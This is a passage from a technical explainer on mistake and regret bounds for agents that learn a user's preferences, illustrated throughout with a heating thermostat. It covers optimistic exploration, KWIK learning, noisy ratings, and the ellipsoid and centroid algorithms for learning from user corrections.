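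| Suboptimal steps, ε = $0.05 and γ = 0.9 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Regret | $100 | $2 |

The first agent loses $0.10 an hour, so every hour counts as a mistake at the smaller tolerance and none does at the larger one. The second agent spends ten hours at 18 but makes only eight suboptimal steps, because V^π depends on the agent's future actions. In the last two of those hours it is about to correct itself, so its normalised value is less than $0.05 below the best. V* is also computed from the agent's current state, so irreversible damage stops counting once it has happened.

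A limit on the number of suboptimal episodes also limits regret. If J out of N episodes are suboptimal, meaning they lose more than ε, and no episode can lose more than L, total regret is at most LJ + εN. The εN term grows with the number of episodes, because the agent can lose up to ε in every episode without any of them counting as suboptimal. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) solves this problem with a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of suboptimal episodes for every tolerance ε at once. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a tolerance.) Uniform-PAC also implies a high-probability limit on regret.

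### At most one suboptimal episode per state

The simplest mistake bound assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the user rates each state exactly the first time she is in it. The agent also needs an upper limit U that no preference value exceeds. It plans with

û(s) = u(s) if the user has rated s, and U if she hasn't

and carries out the plan that looks best.

Let V(π) be the true value of a plan π, and V̂(π) the value the agent computes with û. The agent knows the dynamics and the costs, so the two can differ only because of unrated states, and û is never too low for those. So V̂(π) ≥ V(π) for every plan. Let π̂ be the agent's plan and π* the best one. If π̂ passes only through rated states, the agent's calculation for it is correct, and

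V(π̂) = V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) ≥ V(π*)

The middle step holds because the agent chose the plan with the highest V̂. So π̂ is optimal. If π̂ instead passes through an unrated state, the user rates that state during the episode. This can happen at most once per state, so with |S| states the agent has at most |S| suboptimal episodes, however long it runs.

The limit on suboptimal episodes doesn't depend on the number of possible plans. With three possible temperatures each hour, there are 59,049 different ten-hour plans, but the agent still has at most three suboptimal episodes.

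In the heating example, each hour is an episode. The table shows the net rewards the agent expects, in dollars, under two upper limits.

| Upper limit U | Hour | At 18 | At 20 | At 22 | Choice | Actual net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 3 onwards | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 18 | 0 |
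| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 onwards | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.20 |

With a limit of 0.95, the agent has one suboptimal hour and never tries 22 degrees, because the heating cost rules it out. With a limit of 2, it has two suboptimal hours. The agent tries 22 degrees whenever U is above 1.00.

Setting U too low is much worse than setting it too high. If the designer sets U at $0.25, below the true value of an hour at 20 degrees, the agent tries 18 in the first hour and then expects to lose $0.05 by heating to 20. It stays at 18 forever, and every hour is a mistake. The same happens to an agent that plans with a best guess of $0.25 for an hour at 20, because it never visits 20 and so never corrects the guess.

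Such an agent would eventually find the valuable state if it sometimes acted at random, but this can take a very long time when the state is many steps away. Wen and Van Roy describe a row of N states in which only the last one gives a reward. The agent starts each episode at the other end and has N steps. It must move forward N − 1 times in a row to reach the reward, so an agent that moves at random needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average. With 20 states that is 524,288 episodes, while the optimistic agent with known dynamics has at most 20 suboptimal episodes. Wen and Van Roy's agent doesn't know the dynamics, and they note that other work found much better guarantees for one kind of random exploration when the agent does know them.

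An agent that had to discover deterministic dynamics would need extra time. Ortner shows that trying every action in every state takes at most |S| steps times the number of state-action pairs. For three temperatures with three settings each, that is at most 27 hours.

### What random transitions add

When transitions are random, the agent may choose a plan because of an unrated state and then not reach that state. Suppose that in one hour out of ten, sunshine warms a house set to 22 degrees to 24. The user finds 24 too warm and values it at $0.70, and the heating still costs $0.80.

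With U = 2, the agent tries 22 in the third hour as before and usually learns that it is worth $0.90. But 24 is still unrated, so the agent expects 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.80, or $0.21, from the same setting. This is slightly more than the $0.20 it gets at 20 degrees, so it keeps setting the house to 22 until the sun comes out, which takes about ten hours on average. The setting actually earns only $0.08 an hour, so the agent has about eleven suboptimal hours instead of two.

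The proof needs one change. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy reaches an unrated state during an episode, and G the most by which the agent can overestimate an episode's value. Then V̂(π̂) exceeds V(π̂) by at most pG, so the policy falls short of the best one by at most pG. If it falls short by more than ε, p must be greater than ε/G. Every suboptimal episode therefore has at least an ε/G chance of producing a new rating, and there are only |S| first ratings to collect. So the expected number of suboptimal episodes is at most

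|S| · G / ε

In the sunny house, with four states, G = 2 and ε = 0.10, this allows 80 suboptimal hours. A suboptimal episode is now one in which the agent chose a poor policy, so an hour at 24 degrees that results from a good policy and bad luck doesn't count.

*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same argument for an agent that must also learn the dynamics. The agent treats a state-action pair as known after m visits and assumes the maximum reward elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it falls more than 2ε short of optimal in at most O((m|S||A|/ε) · ln(1/δ)) episodes, where |A| is the number of actions. When the ratings are exact and the dynamics are known, m is one, and the factor |A| disappears because the user rates states, not actions.

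Learning the dynamics would take far more suboptimal decisions. Modi and colleagues cite a proof that in the worst case it takes on the order of |S||A|/ε² suboptimal episodes. Lattimore and Hutter study the case where only the transitions are unknown, which is the reverse of the heating agent's problem. For tasks in which each action has at most two possible results, they prove that the number of suboptimal steps is at most about |S||A| / (ε²(1 − γ)³), ignoring constants and logarithms, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. With three states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 900,000. Lattimore and Hutter measure ε on the discounted total instead of the hourly average, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 80 hours above, but it gives a sense of how many suboptimal decisions the heating agent avoids by starting with a model of the house.

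### Preferences that depend on a few features

One mistake per state is still far too many in a problem as large as Perrault and Boutilier's. The bound is much lower if the preference value is a weighted sum of d known features, as in *CRED*:

u(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the weights w are unknown.

The agent then has to know which values its ratings already determine. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning for this purpose. At each step the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it sees the true output, perhaps with some error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit, called the KWIK bound.

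The inputs may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. This matters because the agent's choices determine what it sees next. Ordinary statistical guarantees usually rely on the assumption that future examples resemble past ones, which fails when the agent changes its policy.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a traveller who repeatedly chooses between three paths. The traveller knows the map and three features of each section of a path (an "edge"). The cost of an edge is the dot product of its features with the weights [1, 2, 0], which the traveller doesn't know. After crossing an edge, the traveller sees its cost.

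| Path | Features of its edges | True cost | Estimate with weights [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four of [1, 1, 1], two of [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [0, 1, 1], one of [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues give the cost of the bottom path as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The edges add up to 14, and the argument works with either figure.)

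A traveller who guesses starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. Its edges with features [1, 1, 1] cost 3 each, and the edge [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations and give each of the other two paths a predicted cost of 14. The traveller therefore keeps taking the middle path forever, at a cost of 13 per trip instead of 12. More experience doesn't help, because every later trip matches the predicted cost of 13.

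A KWIK learner also starts with the middle path, but then works out which other edge costs follow from its observations. The edge with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the learner never has to take it. No combination of the observed features gives [0, 0, 1], so the cost of the top path is unknown. The learner provisionally assumes that the edges with these features cost 0. This gives the top path the lowest estimated cost, 12, so the learner tries it and finds that the edges do cost 0. It has now seen three independent feature lists, which is enough to solve for all the weights, and it stays on the top path after a single suboptimal trip.

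In general, each trip is either optimal or reveals the cost of an edge whose features are linearly independent of the features seen before. There can be at most d such edges, so at most d trips are suboptimal.

The same proof works for ratings. If φ(s) is a linear combination of the features of rated states, the agent can compute u(s) exactly. Otherwise, it uses U. With deterministic dynamics, the agent has at most d suboptimal episodes, regardless of the number of states.

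Suppose the thermostat has nine settings, every half degree from 18 to 22, and comfort is a quadratic function of temperature. The features are 1, x and x², where x is the number of degrees above 18. Ratings of 0, 0.50 and 0.90 at 18, 20 and 22 degrees give u = 0.275x − 0.0125x², so the agent can predict that 21 degrees is worth about $0.71 without trying it. The agent acts suboptimally in at most three hours, instead of the nine that the per-state bound allows.

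Wen and Van Roy extend this to other kinds of function with the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which the values of the earlier ones never determine the value of the next. Their optimistic agent isn't given the dynamics, but it is given a class of functions that contains the true long-run values. In deterministic systems, the number of episodes in which it acts suboptimally is at most the eluder dimension of that class. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that, with an error tolerance of ε, this dimension is at most the number of available options, and for linear functions it is on the order of d · log(1/ε).

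All of this depends on having the right features. The quadratic formula predicts that 24 degrees is worth $1.20, but the user in the sunny house values it at $0.70. If electricity fell to a quarter of its price and 24 degrees cost $0.475, an agent that trusted the formula would choose 24 over 22, expecting it to be slightly better, and lose the user about $0.48 an hour. The agent treats this value as known, so it may ignore the rating that contradicts it. The standard framework assumes that the learner can represent the truth exactly. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) addresses this limitation.

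A designer can also make a weaker assumption. *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (Matsypura, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies routes whose costs a planner knows mainly from a biased simulator. The paper assumes only that the simulator's errors are similar on similar roads, and estimates these errors from a few real measurements. Its method chooses which roads to measure until it can identify the shortest path with high probability. A heating agent could use the average household's preferences in place of the simulator and learn how its user differs. But the planner takes its measurements before committing to a route, so the guarantee limits the number of measurements, not the number of bad trips.

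### Noisy ratings

Real ratings contain errors, and the agent has to average several of them. If ratings lie between 0 and 1 and their errors are independent and average out to zero, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

ratings. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 ratings of a single state. To be 95% sure about all three temperatures at once, the agent has to divide δ by three, and needs 240 ratings of each.

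The formula covers the worst case, in which the user might only answer 0 or 1. If her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $0.10, four ratings are enough for the same accuracy at a single temperature. The designer has to know how large the errors are before relying on so few.

The optimistic agent can handle noise by treating a state as unrated until it has m ratings. This multiplies the mistake bound by m. The agent may also lose up to 2ε an hour without detecting it, because it could overestimate its own policy by ε and underestimate the best one by ε. Distinguishing 20 degrees from 22, which is $0.10 worse, requires an ε of 0.05, which makes m 738. An agent with an upper limit of 0.95 would then keep the house at 18 degrees for a month before trying anything else, costing the user about $148.

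It is better to let the optimism fade gradually. Ortner's algorithm, UCycle, adds an allowance to each average rating that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action. The agent stops choosing a poor option once its average plus the allowance falls below the alternatives. The number of visits needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of how much worse the option is, so the agent abandons an option that is $0.20 worse about four times as quickly as one that is $0.10 worse.

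UCycle is designed for deterministic transitions and noisy rewards. It looks for the best cycle of states to repeat, and with high probability spends at most

6λE · ln(E·T⁴/δ) / ε²

steps in cycles that are more than ε worse than the best one. Here E is the number of state-action pairs and λ the length of the longest cycle that visits no state twice. With E = 9, λ = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 670,000 hours for a run of one year, which has only 8,760. It says nothing useful until the agent has run for about a million hours, or 114 years. Such bounds show how the number of mistakes grows with the size of the problem, but they are poor forecasts for a particular house.

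The limit also grows with T, but only logarithmically. The agent eventually learns everything it needs from exact ratings, but with noisy ones it can never be completely sure that an option it has abandoned is worse, so it occasionally goes back to check.

Ortner also found that an agent can lose reward by checking states too eagerly. Suppose two states each give a reward of 0.5 for every step the agent stays, while moving between them gives none. An agent that always goes to the state with the higher optimistic value stays for two steps, then finds the other state more promising because it knows less about it. It spends every third step moving and earns at most 1/3 per step on average. Its regret therefore grows by at least 1/6 per step forever, even though both states are optimal. UCycle avoids this by committing to a choice for longer and longer periods. A heating agent needs a similar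 rule if changing the temperature has its own cost.

When noisy ratings depend on d features, the agent needs a regression method that can output "I don't know". Li and colleagues reported a KWIK bound for this on the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2009) reduced it to about d/ε⁴. With ten features and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is ten million and d/ε⁴ is 100,000.

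Their algorithm keeps a d × d matrix

Q = (I + Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the feature lists of the ratings it has used. For a new state, it computes the length of the vector Qφ(s). This is small when the agent has seen many ratings of states with similar features. If it is below a threshold α, the agent predicts, and otherwise it says "I don't know" and uses the new rating. The sum of the diagonal entries of Q starts at d and can never fall below zero. Each "I don't know" lowers it by at least α²/2, so there can be at most 2d/α² of them. An accuracy of ε requires α to be roughly proportional to ε², which gives the ε⁴ in the bound.

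Walsh and colleagues tested the method on the same problem the heating agent has, with known transitions and unknown rewards. The agent traded in a small simulated market with three sectors of two stocks each. It received a positive reward for each rising stock it owned and a negative one for each falling stock, but saw only the total. They ran six methods 20 times each for 250 steps. The two versions of the new algorithm learned good policies fastest. The earlier KWIK method and ordinary regression without exploration took longer, and a method that learned each state's reward separately took far longer. Regression with occasional random actions failed to find the correct model. Walsh and colleagues' best methods made far fewer than 250 mistakes before learning good policies, so the worst-case bound was again far above the actual number.

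### Trading mistakes for questions

If the agent can also ask about states the user isn't in, it can avoid mistakes entirely. Before carrying out a plan, it asks about every unrated state the plan might reach, then plans again with the answers. It acts only when the plan contains no unrated states. By the earlier proof, such a plan is optimal.

With exact answers and an upper limit of 0.95, the heating agent asks about 18 and 20 degrees and then heats to 20 from the first hour. With a limit of 2, it asks about all three temperatures. In the sunny house, one question about 24 degrees replaces about ten hours of waiting for the sun. But questions have to be counted as well as mistakes, because counting only mistakes would give a perfect score even to an agent that asked about all 3.5 million states in Perrault and Boutilier's simulation.

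A KWIK learner can also guess whenever it would have output "I don't know". Li and colleagues point out that it will then make at most as many mistakes as its KWIK bound. But avoiding mistakes can take many more questions than the number of mistakes avoided. Suppose the user dislikes exactly one of the 1,024 combinations of ten on-off settings. An agent that assumes every combination is fine makes one mistake, when it first uses the one the user dislikes. An agent that must never be wrong may have to ask 1,023 questions.

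Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, worked out the exchange for yes-or-no predictions when the truth is one of a finite number of hypotheses. With n hypotheses, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) · n^(1/(k+1)) questions, and a refinement for k = 1 lowers this to about √(2n). For a million possible users, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed, at most |
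|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

To see why one mistake saves so many questions, suppose the agent asks only when at least 1,000 of the remaining hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the agent asks at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, which the agent can separate with fewer than 1,000 more questions. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the total from 2,000 to about 1,414.

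The best trade-off between questions and mistakes depends on what each costs the user. If a question costs $0.35 and a mistake costs $50, the guaranteed maximum total is lowest, at about $194, when the agent is allowed three mistakes. If a mistake costs only $0.20, the agent should never ask, and its mistakes will cost at most $4 in total. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as the extreme case in which a mistake has infinite cost and an "I don't know" has finite cost.

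Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. But if a heating agent avoids 22 degrees because it predicts that the user will object, it never finds out whether she would have. Their figures are therefore too optimistic for such an agent, unless the user comments on options it didn't take.

Krueger and colleagues calculate regret by adding the penalty for every observation to the reward the agent loses by choosing badly. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) emphasises that rewards still count when the agent doesn't observe them, because the user is just as cold whether or not the agent asks for a rating.

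Worst-case regret grows faster with the number of rounds, n, when each observation of a reward adds a fixed charge c. An agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations to distinguish two options whose average rewards differ by Δ. Without the charge, each trial of the worse option adds only Δ to regret, so learning which option is better adds about 1/Δ in total. Choosing the worse option in all n rounds would add nΔ. The hardest case for the agent is when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, where regret is on the order of √n. With the charge, each observation adds c however similar the options are, so learning adds about c/Δ². The two amounts are then equal at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and regret is on the order of c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). Over a million rounds with c = 1, the worst-case regret that Krueger and colleagues describe is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when the agent sees every reward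 without charge.

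## Counting suboptimal decisions when the user only corrects mistakes

Few people would rate every hour of heating. A more realistic user leaves the thermostat alone until the agent gets something wrong, then sets it herself. The agent gets no feedback on good decisions, and from a correction it learns what she wants but not how much she prefers it to the agent's choice.

Amin and colleagues call this problem repeated inverse reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

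1. A new task arrives. The agent knows its dynamics and its known rewards or costs, which may differ from those of earlier tasks. The user's preference values u stay the same.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
3. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible value, the user does nothing.
4. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the user shows the agent an optimal policy, or just its occupancy vector.

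In the heating example, each hour can be a task with its own electricity price. The tasks may come in any order, and an adversary who has seen the agent's earlier decisions may even pick them.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

Amin and colleagues' agent keeps an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, that always contains the user's true valuation. It fixes one state's value at zero, since only differences between values matter. For the other d states, the ellipsoid starts as a ball large enough to hold every combination of values between −1 and 1.

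In each round, the agent plans with the centre of the ellipsoid, c, as if it were the true valuation. If the user accepts the plan, the ellipsoid stays the same. If she corrects it, the agent compares the occupancy vector she showed, η*, with its own, η. It keeps the half of the ellipsoid in which

(θ − c) · (η* − η) ≥ 0

where θ is any candidate valuation. It then replaces this half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. The replacement readmits some candidates that the cut removed, but it keeps the computation simple, because a centre and a d × d matrix A describe any ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is the set of θ with (θ − c)ᵀA⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, and v = η* − η, the standard update for d ≥ 2 is

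b = Av / √(vᵀAv)

new c = c + b / (d + 1)

new A = d² / (d² − 1) · (A − 2bbᵀ / (d + 1))

The heating agent has two unknown values, for 20 and 22 degrees, so its ellipsoid is an ellipse. The table shows six hours with ε = $0.05. At half price, heating costs $0.15 an hour at 20 degrees and $0.40 at 22, and 22 is the best temperature at those costs.

| Hour | Price | Estimated u(20), u(22) | Agent's choice | User's response |
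|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 0, 0 | 18 | Changes it to 20 |
| 2 | Full | 0.47, 0 | 20 | None |
| 3 | Half | 0.47, 0 | 20 | Changes it to 22 |
| 4 | Half | 0.31, 0.47 | 20 | Changes it to 22 |
| 5 | Half | 0.21, 0.79 | 22 | None |
| 6 | Full | 0.21, 0.79 | 18 | Changes it to 20 |

In hour 6 the agent repeats its first mistake. The first correction showed that going from 18 to 20 degrees is worth more than $0.35, since it costs $0.30 and leaving the house at 18 lost the user more than $0.05. But the algorithm cuts through the centre of the ellipse, so it recorded only that the step is worth at least zero. That weaker inequality is enough for the proof below, but a designer who wants to spare the user repeated corrections should keep the full inequality as well.

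### Why the mistakes run out

Suppose the agent makes a mistake. The user's policy beats the agent's by more than ε at the true values:

u · (η* − η) − (C* − C) > ε

where C* and C are the costs of the two policies. The agent chose its own policy because it looked at least as good at the centre of the ellipsoid:

c · (η* − η) − (C* − C) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the costs:

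(u − c) · (η* − η) > ε

The true valuation therefore lies in the half the agent keeps. This holds for any known costs, so what the agent has learned stays valid even if the price changes every hour.

Each cut also shrinks the ellipsoid to at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times its previous volume, a standard result from linear programming. With d = 10, every mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume.

The shrinking must eventually stop, because every cut leaves a small region around u intact. If a cut removes some θ, then (θ − c) · (η* − η) is negative, and subtracting it from the previous inequality gives (u − θ) · (η* − η) > ε. The entries of an occupancy vector add up to at most one, so the left side is at most twice the largest gap between u and θ in any state. The agent therefore never removes a θ that is within ε/2 of u in every state. Even if u is at a corner of the starting range, the remaining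 region always contains a ball of radius ε/4.

The starting ball has radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Dividing the logarithm of this factor by the minimum shrinkage per mistake gives the bound:

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. It doesn't depend on the number of tasks or possible policies, and it grows slowly as the tolerance ε shrinks, reaching about 1,571 at ε = 0.01.

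The agent would make far fewer mistakes if the user gave exact ratings instead of corrections, because a correction reveals only an inequality. With exact ratings, an optimistic agent in a deterministic environment with 11 states makes at most 11 mistakes, since each mistake reveals a state's exact rating.

Because the bound grows with the square of d, it is too large to be useful for large problems unless the designer can describe them with features. For the 3.5 million states of Perrault and Boutilier's simulated house, the bound exceeds 10¹⁴ mistakes. If the preference value is a weighted sum of ten features, with weights and features between −1 and 1, the bound falls to about 1,571 mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1. The proof requires dividing the features by ten, which shrinks every loss tenfold, so this tolerance corresponds to ε = 0.01 in the formula.

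### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm makes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their proof draws each of the d unknown values at random between −1 and 1. The tasks come in phases, and each phase has one task for each state j. In that task, the agent chooses between the reference state, worth zero, and state j, worth u(j) plus a known reward.

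An adversary sets the known reward so that, given everything the agent has learned, state j is equally likely to be worth more or less than zero. Any agent then picks the wrong option about half the time, apart from cases too close to count as mistakes. The user's response halves the range of possible values, and in the next phase the adversary adjusts the known reward to the middle of the new range. This continues for about log₂(1/ε) phases, until the range is too narrow for a wrong choice to be suboptimal by more than ε.

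In the heating example, the electricity price would always have to be the one at which the agent is least sure what its user prefers. The binary search for a value uses the same questions, but the agent picks the prices and the user answers before the agent's choices have any consequences.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees a minimum of only about five mistakes on average, while the upper bound is 1,065. The gap comes partly from loose constants and partly from the ellipsoid algorithm itself.

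### Cutting through the centroid

The ellipsoid algorithm loses information each time it replaces the remaining half of an ellipsoid with a new ellipsoid that contains it. An agent could instead keep the exact region consistent with the user's corrections and plan with the region's centroid, or centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. Every mistake would then remove at least 37% of the region instead of 4.4%.

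With the same starting and final volumes, the limit for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 falls from 1,065 to about 106. The agent also no longer needs a ball to start from. Beginning with the cube of possible values and ending with a small cube around the truth gives

number of mistakes ≤ d · ln(4/ε) / 0.459

or about 80. This matches the order of the lower bound.

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses centroid cuts on a closely related problem. A navigation service recommends a route, then sees which route the user takes. It knows each route's travel time, traffic and number of turns, but not how the user weighs them. Amin and colleagues limit the number of large losses, while this paper limits the total loss, to the order of d · log T over T rounds.

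The drawback is that the centroid takes more computation to find as each correction adds a face to the region. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) that Gollapudi and colleagues' method takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round, which is 10¹⁴ for ten features and 1,000 rounds. An agent that ignores losses below ε needs less computation, since it will never receive more than about 80 corrections. It can also estimate the centroid from random points in the region, because Gollapudi and colleagues' version of Grünbaum's theorem allows for cuts that pass slightly to one side of the centroid.

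### Limits on the total loss

Losses smaller than ε can still add up, so later work on the navigation problem, known as online inverse linear optimization, tries to limit the sum of all losses. In that work, the user shows her choice in every round, even when the agent was nearly right.

Sakaue and colleagues matched the d · log T limit without storing the region. Their agent keeps a single estimate of the weights and a matrix that records which directions it has learned about, so the computation per round doesn't grow with T. The limit on total loss still grew logarithmically with T.

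Several results removed the dependence on T in 2026. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit proportional to d, however long the agent runs. After each correction, the agent moves its estimate towards what the user chose. It takes long steps in directions it knows little about and short ones in directions it has often corrected. A change to how the matrix grows keeps the sum of squared step lengths finite.

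*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the order to √d, the lowest possible, but its algorithm is too slow for practical use. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached the same order with a fast algorithm. It modifies Cai and colleagues' method so that the agent stops treating a direction as explored once its estimate has moved far enough in that direction. Colosseum, an automated research system built on Gemini 4, found the proof.

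Gupta and colleagues' limit is 12.75√d when the weights and options are vectors of length at most one. Ten preference values between −1 and 1 can form a vector of length √10, which raises the limit to 12.75d, or about 128. Known costs cancel here just as they did in the mistake bound. Since each mistake costs more than ε, dividing by ε also limits the number of mistakes:

| Method | d = 10, ε = 0.1 | d = 10, ε = 0.01 | d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
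|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid (Amin and colleagues) | 1,065 | 1,571 | 121,000 |
| Centroid, starting from the cube | 80 | 131 | 804 |
| Total loss divided by ε (Gupta and colleagues) | 1,275 | 12,750 | 12,750 |

The centroid is best throughout when performance is measured by the number of mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' method makes more sense when small losses matter, or when there are too many unknown values to compute a centroid.

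An agent can keep making mistakes forever even if its total loss is finite. It could lose 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, and never lose more than a dollar in total. Sakaue notes that his result does not guarantee a finite number of suboptimal recommendations. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) does prove that the number is finite, counting mistakes of any size, when every option is a list of whole numbers within fixed limits and the user always has a single best choice. Two different options then can't be arbitrarily close, which rules out an endless series of shrinking mistakes.

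*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) bounds the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once, much as Uniform-PAC does. The agent lists many candidate valuations at several levels of precision and gives each a weight. For each option, it adds up the weights of the candidates under which that option is close to optimal, then takes the option with the largest total. When the user shows her choice, the agent deletes every candidate under which that choice is not close to optimal. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate under which the agent's own choice was not close to optimal.

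The total weight never rises, because the agent's option had at least as much support as the user's. But at each level of precision, a candidate close to the truth is never eliminated, and its weight doubles whenever the agent makes a mistake larger than that level's tolerance. Its weight can't exceed the total, so the number of such mistakes is limited. With ten features, the agent makes at most 58 mistakes with a loss greater than one eighth of the largest possible loss. The method is impractical, though, because by Kitaoka's count it needs up to ⌈log₂T⌉ · (12T)^d weights, or about 6 × 10⁴¹ for ten features and 1,000 rounds.

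### Learning from single runs

So far, the user has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In practice, she sees one run of the agent's policy and responds with one run of her own. Amin and colleagues adapt their algorithm to this, but randomness in the runs causes three difficulties.

A good policy can have an unlucky run, so the user can't judge a policy by its outcome. Amin and colleagues have her judge individual actions instead. An action is a mistake if taking it and then behaving optimally is more than ε worse than behaving optimally from the start.

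The user begins her demonstration where the agent made the mistake, because she might never reach that situation if she began from the start of the task. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires a demonstration of 48 steps, or two days of hourly heating decisions.

The user's demonstration also depends on chance, so the agent can't safely cut the ellipsoid after just one. Instead, it collects a batch of demonstrations, averages the difference between the user's occupancies and its own, and makes one cut per batch. The number of mistakes rises to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithms, and the factor 1/ε² is 100 when ε = 0.1.

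The agent plans with the same centre until a batch is complete, so the user may have to correct the same mistake repeatedly, which would be very frustrating. A designer can avoid this where the dynamics are nearly deterministic, because one demonstration then shows the user's occupancies almost exactly.

### Few corrections don't mean the agent knows the user

After hour 2 in the example, the agent believes that 22 degrees is no more comfortable than 18. If the price of electricity never changed, the agent would keep the house at 20 forever without another correction. A user who saw this record might well conclude that the agent had learned her preferences, but it would fail as soon as electricity became cheap.

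Cai and colleagues point out that a learner never has to identify the user's objective to keep total loss low, because no amount of data separates objectives that lead to the same choices. Amin and colleagues give a condition under which mistakes do reveal u. If no possible task could make the agent err again, however it breaks ties, then its estimate of u is within ε of the truth in every state. But the agent doesn't choose its tasks, so it can't ensure that this condition is met. A long run without corrections doesn't show that it has been met either, because the tasks in that period may not have exposed the errors in the agent's estimate.

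A KWIK learner would output "I don't know" when the price halves. The ellipsoid algorithm acts on the centre of its ellipsoid without a warning, although it has the information to give one. Within the ellipsoid, the difference in preference value between two policies can exceed the centre's estimate by up to √(vᵀAv), where v is the difference between their occupancy vectors. In hour 3, 22 degrees is $0.72 an hour worse than 20 at the centre of the ellipse, but more than a dollar better at some other points in it. An agent that checked this bound could have asked the user before acting.

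### Users who miss mistakes

The mistake bound assumes that the user notices every loss above ε. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the user only has to decide whether the policy is good enough, without measuring the loss. They add that if she doesn't realise a policy is suboptimal, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

The second argument works for discomfort, which a user will almost certainly notice, but not for costs that show up later. Suppose the agent keeps the house at 22 degrees at full price. The user is comfortable and has no reason to touch the thermostat, so the agent has made no mistakes by Amin and colleagues' argument, even though she loses $0.10 an hour.

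Occasionally missing a mistake does less harm, because a missed mistake doesn't change the ellipsoid and so can't mislead the agent. If the user notices each mistake with probability q, the expected number of mistakes is at most the original limit divided by q. With ten unknown values and a user who notices one mistake in five, the limit rises from 1,065 to about 5,300. If she never notices some kind of mistake, there is no limit. A designer can help by showing her the running cost next to the temperature, so that she judges the same net reward as the agent.

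### Users who correct badly

Corrections can be imperfect, because the proof uses only the fact that the user's policy is better than the agent's. If each correction improves on the agent's policy by at least $0.01 an hour, the bound holds with 0.01 in place of ε, so with ten unknown values the agent makes at most 1,571 mistakes. Cai and colleagues' limit on total loss requires only that the user's choice be at least as good as the agent's.

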